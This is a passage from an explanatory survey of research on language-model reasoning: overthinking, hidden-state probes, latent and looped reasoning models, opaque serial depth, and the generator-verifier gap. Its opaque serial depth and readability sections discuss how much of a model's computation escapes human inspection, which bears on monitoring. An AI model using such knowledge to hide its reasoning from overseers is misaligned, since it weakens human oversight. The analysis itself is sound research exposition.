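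*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that models answered up to 25.8% of GPQA questions correctly with a smaller thinking budget but incorrectly with a larger one. The figure was lower but still substantial after excluding budgets that cut answers short. Between 86% and 94% of these questions showed this reversal in only one model. The paper concludes that overthinking depends more on the model than on the question, but inconsistent answers to hard questions would produce a similar pattern.

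The clearest declines in accuracy come from questions designed to distract. In one task from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant puzzles or computer code, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were mathematical. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest of five reasoning chains per question to 30% for the longest. Question difficulty can't explain this drop, because all five chains answered the same question, but confusion may have made the model write more. When Gema and colleagues varied length by asking for different reasoning budgets, Opus 4's accuracy still fell but R1's did not. The 2025 models they tested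 showed no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

One explanation for such declines is that each step risks an error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy first rises and then falls with chain length because errors accumulate. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error, a 100-step chain would be free of errors only 37% of the time. But models correct some of their errors, so they would reach the right answer more often than this.

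### Which chains are still running

Comparing chains of different lengths can also make thinking look harmful when it isn't. Suppose three of four chains currently have the right answer and two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the chains still running falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate the two effects with an exact identity. If A(T) is 1 when the model would answer correctly after T tokens and 0 otherwise, and M(T) is the average of A(T) over the chains still running, then for a later budget T′

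M(T′) − M(T) = E[A(T′) − A(T) | running at T′] + (E[A(T) | running at T′] − E[A(T) | running at T])

The first term is the change in answers within the same chains. The second comes from the departure of chains that have finished.

To measure both effects, they copied each chain every 512 tokens, ended the copy's thinking and made the model answer at once, while the original continued. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy among the chains still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Further thinking raised accuracy within chains by 8.5 points, but the average lost 16.8 points as chains finished and dropped out of it. They found a gain from the first effect and a loss from the second in six models. In a longer run, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the estimated gain within chains was 7.9 points, but its confidence interval ran from −4.4 to 21.8, so further thinking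 may have slightly reduced accuracy. They tested only mathematical reasoning and models of up to 8 billion weights.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues kept all 60 AIME problems at every budget, so this effect can't explain why accuracy fell in those results. They also found lower accuracy in chains that ran long without prompting and took this as confirmation, but the effect may explain that finding.

Zhou, Rong and Lin also directly measured the harm from continued reasoning. They took 379 places in the reasoning where the 1.5-billion-weight model would have answered correctly and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy could only fall from there, and it fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the places, all four continuations kept the right answer. Even stopping each chain at its best moment, which requires the answer key, gained only 1.8 percentage points for this model and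 2.5 for a larger one.

Another test inserted a false correction with a wrong answer at 90 of these points. The model was right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could continue thinking, almost the same as without the false correction. So interrupting a model can make it much less accurate than it would be with a few more tokens.

Predicting whether the final answer will be right isn't enough to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Two chains of thought may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer in the first chain but lower it in the second.

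### When the answer becomes readable

If a model has settled on an answer before it finishes its chain of thought, the rest of the chain may add nothing. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* by training small probes to predict the final answer from the hidden states at each point in a chain. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on the tasks.

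One task was parity, in which the model counts how often a digit appears in a list and decides whether the total is even or odd. After the model had counted all but the last digit in the list, the probe was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. After the last digit, it was right 97% of the time for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen. The last digit was in the prompt throughout, so with one digit to go the network could probably have worked out the answer in a single pass, but apparently it didn't.

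On questions that depend more on general knowledge, the probes often picked up the answer near the start of the chain, but these early predictions were usually less accurate than the model's own immediate answers. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression of the answer, not a plan for reaching it. When the probe was very confident after the first five tokens, they skipped the rest of the chain. They did this on 16.2% of the questions in a common-sense test and never on parity. For Qwen, the average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

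A probe is also limited, in the sense of V-information, in what it can extract from the hidden states. When it fails, the answer may still be there in a form that the probe can't use. Even when the probe finds the answer, the network may not be using it.

Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that researchers should treat reasoning as mainly a process in the hidden states, with the text as a partial report of it. He cites work in which researchers could tell from the hidden states whether an answer was correct before they could tell from the text, so the model could stop early with little or no loss. But he makes an exception for tasks that force a model to write out intermediate steps, and he counts probes as evidence only about timing unless changing the hidden states also changes the answer. With those qualifications, his view is compatible with the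 parity result.

### Four uses of a chain

Whether knowledge grows during a chain depends on what the chain is doing.

In **retrieval**, the fact is already in the weights and the chain of thought helps the model recall it, as with many of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. "Uncovering" describes this well, because the model can now state and act on a stored fact that it couldn't use before. Its algorithmic knowledge therefore grows, but it gains no new fact about the world.

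Derivation is the strongest case for the view that thinking adds knowledge. A proof by He and colleagues shows that if a reasoning chain raises accuracy above what a network of limited depth can reach, no shallow computation could have written that chain, even approximately. Later tokens have to use the results of earlier ones, and longer inputs take more of these dependent steps. In their tests, erasing the chains lowered open models' accuracy by up to 82 points on AIME, a larger drop than on MATH-500. The prompt and weights may determine the answer, as 8,051 determines its factor 83, but the model could not have given that answer in one pass from any earlier state.

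Search adds knowledge when the model can tell that it has succeeded. If a model factors 8,051 by trial division, each failed division rules out a candidate, and a successful one confirms a factor. A chain of reasoning that lists candidates without testing them may include the right one, but the model still has to guess which one it is. If the test comes from outside, such as an experiment or a grader with the answer key, the search can also bring in new information, and the data-processing inequality no longer limits the result to what the model started with.

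In **justification**, the model settles on an answer before the chain starts, then writes an argument for it. This adds no knowledge, though it may raise the model's confidence, even in a false answer. The text can look just like a derivation. An argument supports an answer only if the model would have dropped the answer had the argument failed. Testing this requires changing a step in the chain and letting the model continue.

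## Models that loop internally before answering

A step in a chain of thought can be changed only if the model writes it down. Some newer models do extra computation before answering without writing anything, either by feeding a hidden state back in as input or by running the same layers several times. These models use no thinking tokens, so all their answers would count as single-pass knowledge, even if they had done as much sequential work as a model that wrote a long chain.

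### Feeding a hidden state back

In an ordinary model, the written token is the only thing passed from the top layer of one pass to the bottom layer of the next. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed back the whole hidden state instead. In their method, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode. In this mode, the final hidden state from each pass, called a continuous thought, goes into the next pass where the next token's embedding would normally go. After a fixed number of thoughts (six for school word problems), a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

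Nobody knows what a correct continuous thought looks like, so Hao and colleagues could not train the thoughts towards a target directly. They began with written reasoning and removed it gradually. At stage k of training, they replaced the first k written steps with continuous thoughts and trained the model to predict the remaining text. They used the prediction error to adjust the earlier passes that had produced the thoughts. This training favors thoughts that help predict the remaining text, whether or not they encode the deleted steps.

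They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using GSM8K and ProsQA. ProsQA is a logic test they created, in which the model must follow statements such as "every grimpus is a rorpus" through a network with many dead ends.

| Training and answering method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
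| Gradual training, but with identical pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Gradual training, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On GSM8K, continuous thoughts gave two-thirds of the gain from a written chain of thought and used about a third as many tokens. Without the gradual schedule, the method scored 14.4%, slightly worse than answering immediately.

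On ProsQA, continuous thoughts beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute the gain to a search that keeps several routes open, but their own control runs make this unlikely. Their evidence for a search comes from making the model return to text partway through. After one thought, it spread its probability over several next concepts, with at most 0.33 on any of them. After two, it put 0.87 on a concept from a different branch. But in the control runs, pause tokens did almost as well as continuous thoughts, even though pause tokens, like other filler, can't carry a search from one pass to the next.

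Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested the explanation directly. They retrained Coconut and a related method, CODI, on GPT-2 and on a Llama model with about a billion weights. On ProsQA and a similar logic test, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained models that could each answer immediately, with a written chain or with continuous thoughts, so all three methods had the same training data. On the logic tests, Coconut's advantage over immediate answers disappeared and CODI's was at most 0.4 points. Wang counts the success of continuous reasoning on search problems as evidence that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states, and these results weaken that part of his case.

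On word problems, the models did need their internal thoughts, but written chains of thought still scored higher. The size of the benefit varied between replications. With the Llama model, Coconut scored 35.7%, compared with the 45.3% reported earlier, while answering immediately scored 30.1%. CODI scored 56.0%, close to the 59.4% for a written chain.

A 2026 design keeps the text and feeds back the hidden state as well. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the two into one input:

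input = (Wᴴ h) ⊙ σ(Wᴳ e)

Here h is the last hidden state, e is the embedding of the token just written, and Wᴴ and Wᴳ are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number in Wᴳe into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number, so the token controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation in a pass.

Feedback makes training difficult because each position in a text has to wait for the one before it, whereas training normally handles all positions in parallel. Wang, Cai and colleagues approximate the feedback by running the whole text through the network two or three times, each time giving every position the hidden state that its left neighbor had on the previous run. They did this only in the last quarter of training. With two runs, the feedback became unstable when it continued for longer than in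 training, but using three runs in 3% of the batches kept it stable.

They trained models with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, one of these models scored 68.1% on GSM8K with the feedback switched off and 70.7% with it on. Running the prompt through the network a second time raised the score to 73.1%. On MATH-500, the feedback raised the score from 45.4% to 49.0%. Because the weights are the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the feedback well. The model also beat an ordinary model trained on the same text, which scored 68.4% on GSM8K, but that comparison is harder to interpret because its training took 1.5 times as much computation. An ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1% on GSM8K and still did better than the feedback model on one of two coding tests.

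### Running the same layers again

Another way to add steps is to reuse layers within a pass. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide a network into an opening part P, a block R that can run any number of times, and a closing part C. For an input x and r loops,

e = P(x), sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r, output = C(s_r)

where the starting state s₀ is random. Every loop reads the processed question e again. Geiping and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, which needs the data at each step and not only at the start. Without e, the final state could depend only on the random starting point.

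Huginn has 3.5 billion weights in eight layers, two at the start, four in the block that loops and two at the end. With 32 loops, a pass runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of loops varied randomly during training, with an average of 32, so users can choose the number when they ask a question. Training needed no examples of step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on reasoning tests rose with more loops, and it kept rising for longer on GSM8K than on OpenBookQA, which requires less reasoning. With enough loops, a pass takes as much computation as one through a 50-billion-weight model.

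*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that Huginn still scored much higher on GSM8K with a written chain of thought than with any number of loops alone. Each loop also adds delay, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software stores a separate copy of the work on earlier tokens for every loop, which increases memory use.

Models that loop internally have done best on puzzles. Ge and Liao review several tiny networks that improve a hidden state over many cycles and must produce an answer at each stage of training. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from 2025, has 27 million weights, was trained on roughly 1,000 examples, and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Two language models of the same period, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Claude 3.7, scored 34.5% and 21.2%. On Sudoku, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's intermediate grids contain fewer and fewer rule violations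 as the cycles continue.

The hierarchy in the name refers to two modules that update at different speeds. When researchers replaced both with a single eight-layer network that ran repeatedly, it did about as well on Sudoku. The later Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, did better than the original. A simpler design with only one hidden state matched it on Sudoku, as long as every step also received the starting state. Removing that input made the results much worse, which fits Geiping and colleagues' reason for feeding the question into their block on every loop.

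The repetition explains only part of these scores. Replacing attention with a simpler layer raised accuracy on a hard Sudoku set from about 75% to about 87%, and larger batches and longer training also helped a lot. These networks produce answers in a fixed format, such as a filled grid. Ge and Liao leave open whether the approach would work for language, where a question has no single correct output to converge on.

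### What a loop is worth

Running a block four times costs as much computation as running four different blocks, so loops need to be compared with the extra layers that the same computation could have paid for. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models of the same depth, with 20 layers of computation per token. Some had 20 different layers, and others ran a smaller block two, four or eight times. They fitted the prediction error L with

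L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^−α + B D^−β

where N_once is the number of weights used once, N_rec the number in the repeated block, r the number of loops and D the amount of training text. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, looping a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if it were 0, repeats would add nothing.

They found φ = 0.46, so running a block four times has the same effect as 4^0.46, or about 1.9, blocks. A model with 410 million weights that loops four times does about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion. The exponent rose to 0.65 when the hidden state had several parallel streams. It fell to 0.38 when training used only the last few loops to adjust the weights, a shortcut that Geiping and colleagues also took to save memory.

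The error here is measured on predicting web text, which depends on facts as well as reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal computation in which looped models did worse than unlooped ones on factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning. Looping adds computation steps but not the new weights that extra layers would provide for storing facts.

Studies disagree about how many loops are useful, partly because they compare different things. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) compares loops with extra layers and finds the largest marginal benefit at two loops. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) adds loops to already trained models and finds that three loops give the most improvement for the computation used and that gains level off after five. At twice the usual computation, a small Qwen model averaged 64.1 on seven mathematics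 and coding tests with this method, compared with 52.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement was clearest where the gains from longer written reasoning were starting to level off. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), a model with stabilizing techniques kept improving slowly up to 12 loops, while one without them quickly became unstable.

Training limits may explain some of the early plateaus. In the first experiments of *Parcae* (2026), models trained with more than eight loops did worse than one trained with eight, but those runs adjusted the weights using only the last four loops. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reviews the evidence and describes it as mixed. Looped models beat ordinary ones with the same number of weights and the same training data, but do worse than ordinary ones of the same depth when developers can choose the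 best model size and amount of data. The review also cites a looped model whose advantage grew with scale, though its design and data are not public.

### Which of these is one pass?

Counting layers shows how these designs compare. The table gives the number of layers that run one after another before the answer.

| Design | Layers in sequence | What one round passes to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 40 layers, immediate answer | 40 | nothing, since there is only one round |
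| 8-layer block, 32 loops | 256 | the whole hidden state |
| 40 layers, 1,000 thinking tokens | about 40,000 | one token, about 17 bits |
| 40 layers, 1,000 continuous thoughts | about 40,000 | the whole hidden state |

The 17-bit limit applies only to information that returns from the top of the network to the bottom. As Wang, Cai and colleagues explain, the hidden states from earlier positions stay in memory, but only layers above 20 can read a state from layer 20. If a result took all 40 layers to compute, the model can process it further only by writing it down or working it out again.

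Pollard's rho, the factoring method that repeatedly squares a number, shows when the limit matters. If each round of squaring again takes four layers, the 40-layer model has room for 10 rounds when it answers immediately, and the looped block has room for 64. Thinking tokens can allow many more rounds, but the model has to write out the current number whenever it runs out of layers. When factoring 8,051, that number fits in 13 bits, so a single token could hold it. When factoring a 40-digit number, it can take 133 bits, which need at least eight tokens. The looped block never has to write the number out because it can keep it in its hidden state, which in Huginn has 5,280 values at each position.

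Two possible definitions of a forward pass both seem flawed for models that loop internally. If a pass ends when the model outputs a token, the 256 layers of the looped block are one pass, but so are the 40,000 layers behind 1,000 continuous thoughts, because the model outputs nothing until the end. That seems too broad for a definition meant to capture what a model knows at once. If a pass is one trip through the weights, the looped block takes 32 passes. But the loop can be unrolled into an ordinary 256-layer network whose layers share weights. The two networks compute exactly the same answers, so it would be odd to say that one knows them at once and the other has to deliberate.

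A third option is to define deliberation as computation whose amount can vary with the question. This would include Huginn, whose loops a user can increase for harder problems, and exclude a network that always runs its layers twice. It would also exclude a written chain of thought with a fixed length, which looks like deliberation by ordinary standards. None of these definitions gives a natural boundary, so reporting the number of steps is better than deciding what counts as a pass.

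In the tests where GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought, both models had zero thinking tokens. If Astra runs its layers more than once, the two models still did not have the same compute budget.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a network's depth in a way that doesn't depend on what counts as a layer or a pass. They describe the network as a circuit whose gates do simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one. Multiplying many pairs of numbers adds only one step to the circuit's depth, because the multiplications can happen in parallel. Adding up n numbers in pairs adds about log₂ n steps. By this count, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9.

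Many circuits can compute the same function, so the network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest one. The definition allows only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights, because otherwise a giant lookup table could store every answer at very little depth. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible, but any circuit within the size limit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth.

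**Opaque serial depth** is the greatest depth between any points in the computation that a person can interpret, such as written tokens. If only input and output tokens count as interpretable, the upper bound is 4,490 for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Longer texts barely change these bounds. For the largest model, making the text 100 times longer adds about 130 steps.

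An ordinary transformer's opaque depth doesn't grow with the number of thinking tokens, because every token ends an opaque stretch of computation. If a model uses continuous thoughts that nobody can interpret, its opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of thoughts. If a model can store hidden states in a memory and read them back in later conversations, its opaque depth can't be bounded from the network and the length of the text alone.

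The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that deciding this takes judgment. Redwood Research proposes a more precise but fairly permissive rule, so that developers can apply the measure before they train a model. A point counts only if it outputs text or similar material that the model learned to produce by imitating human examples, and later training doesn't turn that output into a code for something else. Training also must not adjust the outputs directly, as if they were continuous numbers. A written chain of thought that becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning still counts, but Coconut's thoughts do not. Writing ordinary text doesn't help the full-bandwidth transformer on this measure, because its hidden state also passes from step to step.

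For a standard transformer, Redwood Research estimates the depth as

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where width is the number of values in a hidden state and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 40 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 40 × 82 = 3,280, with or without 1,000 thinking tokens. At the same width and text length, the 8-layer block looped 32 times comes to about 21,000, and 1,000 continuous thoughts in the 40-layer model come to about 3.3 million. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000, according to Redwood Research.

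Each possible unit for an inference budget leaves something out:

- **Thinking tokens** are easy to count, but they miss every loop.
- **Layers** include loops, but the amount of sequential work in a layer varies between designs.
- **Operations**, the total amount of arithmetic, apply to any design, but the same total can pay for many short chains or one long one.
- **Opaque serial depth** covers layers and loops on one scale, but is the same for 10 thinking tokens as for 10,000.

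Opaque depth therefore covers only the part of a model's computation that isn't written out, and it should be reported with the number of tokens. It also counts the steps a design allows, and a network may use far fewer, as Coconut did on ProsQA. Unusual designs can distort the measure too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high opaque depth comes from long sequences of operations that take very little compute, and Redwood Research attributes this result to a flaw in the definition.

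### Reading the hidden steps

Continuous thoughts are harder to read than text, but researchers can sometimes recover the steps. For the word problems where the thoughts mattered, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the logit lens to list the ten most likely tokens for each thought. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In a Coconut model that answered correctly, the top token was 30 for one thought, 40 for a later one and 70 for the last, which are the two products and their sum.

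To check this on a larger scale, they worked backwards from the answer and searched the thoughts for every step of a known correct solution, in the right order. They found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. Random solutions from other problems matched only 2% to 8% of the time, so the ten-token lists rarely contained a full solution by chance. But for three of the four models, the search succeeded this often only when it could take numbers from the question. Without those numbers, the rate for these models was 8% to 17%, because the thoughts usually held the results of steps but not the numbers that went into them.

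A number can appear in a thought without the model using it, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also guessed which calculation each thought contained, changed one number in the question, and checked whether the thought's top number changed to the new result. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could build a full solution this way for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such changes had to succeed at each step, and for 67% when all three had to. The procedure does not require a known solution, so they could also apply it to wrong answers. They found a full solution for those much less often, by up to 62 percentage points.

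These results cover small models solving elementary arithmetic, and the test with changed numbers used only 460 problems with convenient numbers. Both methods train models on written solutions, which may be why the models' thoughts resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models that learn to reason in hidden states during pretraining may be harder to read. Huginn is one such model. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* applied similar tools to Huginn's loops on arithmetic and found little sign of organized steps, though it doesn't rule them out.

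A model's measured depth can depend on whether its thoughts are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether continuous thoughts might count as interpretable if a tool could translate them into tokens. If they did, a Coconut model would have roughly the opaque depth of a single pass. Otherwise, it would have several times as much. On Dilgren and Wiegreffe's evidence, the same model could get the lower figure on a problem it solved and the higher one on a problem it got wrong. Redwood Research's rule avoids this by never counting such thoughts as interpretable, but it also treats a chain of legible sums like Carmen's as completely hidden.

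## Recognizing a correct answer without being able to produce it

A model's hidden states can contain information that its output doesn't show. One sign of this is a model that answers a question wrongly but picks out the right answer when shown it. The **generator–verifier gap** is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognizes them.

### Checking a factor and finding one

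One multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, but finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions. Adding two digits to a number multiplies the range of possible divisors by ten but makes the multiplication only slightly longer.

Complexity theorists describe the difference between finding a solution and checking one with two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) states that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than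 checking one, which overstates what theorists have proved about P and NP.

Even a proof that P and NP differ would settle little about a particular model. P and NP concern how the work grows as problems get longer, while a model faces questions of limited length and may have memorized some of the answers. Factoring might also be easy even then, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

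A model can also recognize an answer it can't produce when the question requires no search, such as who played bass in Love and Money. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish factual gaps between recognizing and producing an answer from computational ones. They suggest that facts are easier to verify than to produce because verifying only requires choosing between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while producing a name requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right.

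Recognizing a correct answer is better evidence of stored knowledge when the answer is a fact than when it is the factors of a number. A calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without having stored the factors. A model that reliably accepts Bobby Paterson as the name of the bassist and rejects other names must be using something it stored, because no calculation can confirm the name.

### Knowledge as ranking

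Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, build a definition of knowledge on this kind of recognition. (Gekhman also led the later *Thinking to Recall*.) Take a question q, a set A of correct answers, which includes different wordings, and a set W of plausible wrong ones. A scoring function S uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge, relative to S, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

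K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

where a is a correct answer and w a wrong one. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question.

Suppose a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the correct answer outscores three of them. Then K = 3/4 = 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, so 0.75 is halfway between guessing and a perfect ranking. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has full knowledge of a fact only if K = 1.

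The result depends on the scoring function. An external function can use only the model's token probabilities. The researchers tried three: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when asked. An internal function can also use hidden states. The researchers trained a probe, a linear classifier that uses the hidden state after the question and answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal function ranks answers better than every external one.

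For example, one question for Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58. It's a Volvo bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The six candidate answers were two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The table shows the scores for three of the candidates.

| Scoring function | BMW | Volvo | Volvo Buses | Pairs ranked correctly |
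|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 0.761 | 0.012 | about 0 | 3 of 8 |
| Same, adjusted for length | 0.873 | 0.110 | 0.001 | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | 0.941 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.024 | 0.080 | 0.465 | 8 of 8 |

Someone who asked Gemma the question would usually get "BMW". By the probe's scores, the same model has full knowledge of the answer.

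### What three small models recognized

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model grade them. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it to the candidates.

The probe had a higher K than the best external function for every model and every type of question. Its K was 40% higher on average (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external function, so even without a probe, the models judged answers better than they produced them.

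For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9%, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. A separate count gives 7.2%, including only questions where no correct answer appeared in the samples and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

These cases limit what more sampling can achieve. Choosing the most probable token at every step gave an average accuracy of 21.2%, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples gave 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates whenever it was missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. The extra 8.3 points come from correct answers that the probe would have chosen but the model did not generate in 1,000 samples. Choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have given 44.3% without adding the reference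 answer, though some of those correct samples were probably lucky guesses.

"Never generated" here means that the correct answer did not appear in 1,000 short answers given without thinking. In *Thinking to Recall*, larger models used thinking to recall answers they almost never gave without it, so a chain of thought might have recovered some of the 9%. *Inside-Out* did not test this, and the cost of the experiments limited it to models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

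### The gap in newer models

Davidson and colleagues tested much stronger models and studied how the gap arises in training. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on ten paraphrases of each. The training data contained only statements. All the models learned to confirm the facts before they could state them. The gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models.

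Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and leveled off higher. Every model could reason before answering, so the gap can't be the result of preventing them from reasoning.

The tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 used real records that websites cover to different degrees, namely stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, correctly gave the scores of 50% of NBA games from around 2013. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

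These figures exaggerate the gap, because a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a guessed basketball score is almost always wrong. The model's average accuracy as a judge was 84%. A model that knew 68% of the scores and guessed on the rest would also average 84%, since 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84. So the fairer comparison is 68% with 50%.

Higher reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve either ability. This looks different from Calderon and colleagues' results, in which thinking recovered many stored facts. One possible reason is that few related facts could help a model recall a basketball score. Another is that Davidson and colleagues compared levels of reasoning effort, and even the low setting may have given the model most of the benefit.

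### When a model disagrees with its own answers

A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by producing a right answer and then rejecting it. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. If models were only asked for correct answers, one that called everything correct would appear perfectly consistent. On some tasks, the prompt therefore requested a wrong answer half the time, and the test was whether the model then judged that answer wrong. On others, the model had to pick its own answer from two options in random order. Random guessing would give 50% consistency on both kinds of task.

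GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, 60%. GPT-4 was consistent 95% of the time on trivia but only 62% on a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation. These models are now three years old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

To make Alpaca more consistent, Li and colleagues fine-tuned it only on cases where its answer and its judgment of that answer agreed. Consistency rose to 93%, and both its answers and its judgments became more accurate. Nobody told the model which answers were right, so filtering for agreement must have kept more right answers than wrong ones. Greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy, because a model that approves all its answers, including the wrong ones, is perfectly consistent.

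*RankAlign* (2025) criticizes this test for treating agreement as yes-or-no and for covering only answers the model itself generates. It instead requires the generator and validator to agree over all candidate answers, which would include those that never appear in 1,000 samples.

But even an ideal speaker would not meet that demand. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply. A validator should give a high score to "myocardial infarction" as well as to "heart attack", since either answer is right. A generator should still prefer "heart attack", because people say it more often.

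They correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. If G is the probability of an answer y when the prompt asks for a correct one, and G′ is its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one, the corrected score is

s(y) = log G(y) − log G′(y)

Suppose "myocardial infarction" has a probability of 0.02 when the prompt asks for a correct answer and 0.0002 when it asks for an incorrect one, while "stroke" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.2. The first prompt alone favors "stroke", but dividing each answer's first probability by its second gives ratios of 100 for "myocardial infarction" and 0.25 for "stroke". Rodriguez and colleagues prove that, for an ideal agent, the validator's odds equal this ratio times a factor. They assume the factor is close to 1 because nobody can compute it for a real model. If it is 1, the odds are 100 to 1 for "myocardial infarction" and 1 to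 4 for "stroke", which correspond to probabilities of about 99% and 20%.

They measured how often a correct answer to a prompt outscores a wrong one, which is essentially K. A simpler version of the correction subtracts the log probability of the text without any prompt. On instructions such as "write an email with at least ten placeholders", it raised this rate for Gemma 2 9B from 57.5% to 81.0% with no training. When the task was to name members of a category, such as birds, asking for wrong answers raised the rate from 66.9% to 81.2%.

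According to the paper, both versions also brought generator and validator scores closer together on every task, but in its coding results the correlation fell from 34% to 22% with the simpler version.

Some of the apparent gap therefore comes from comparing a judgment with a raw probability, which also depends on how common a phrase is. This doesn't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because P(True), the external function that came closest to the probe, is itself a judgment.

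### Choosing among samples

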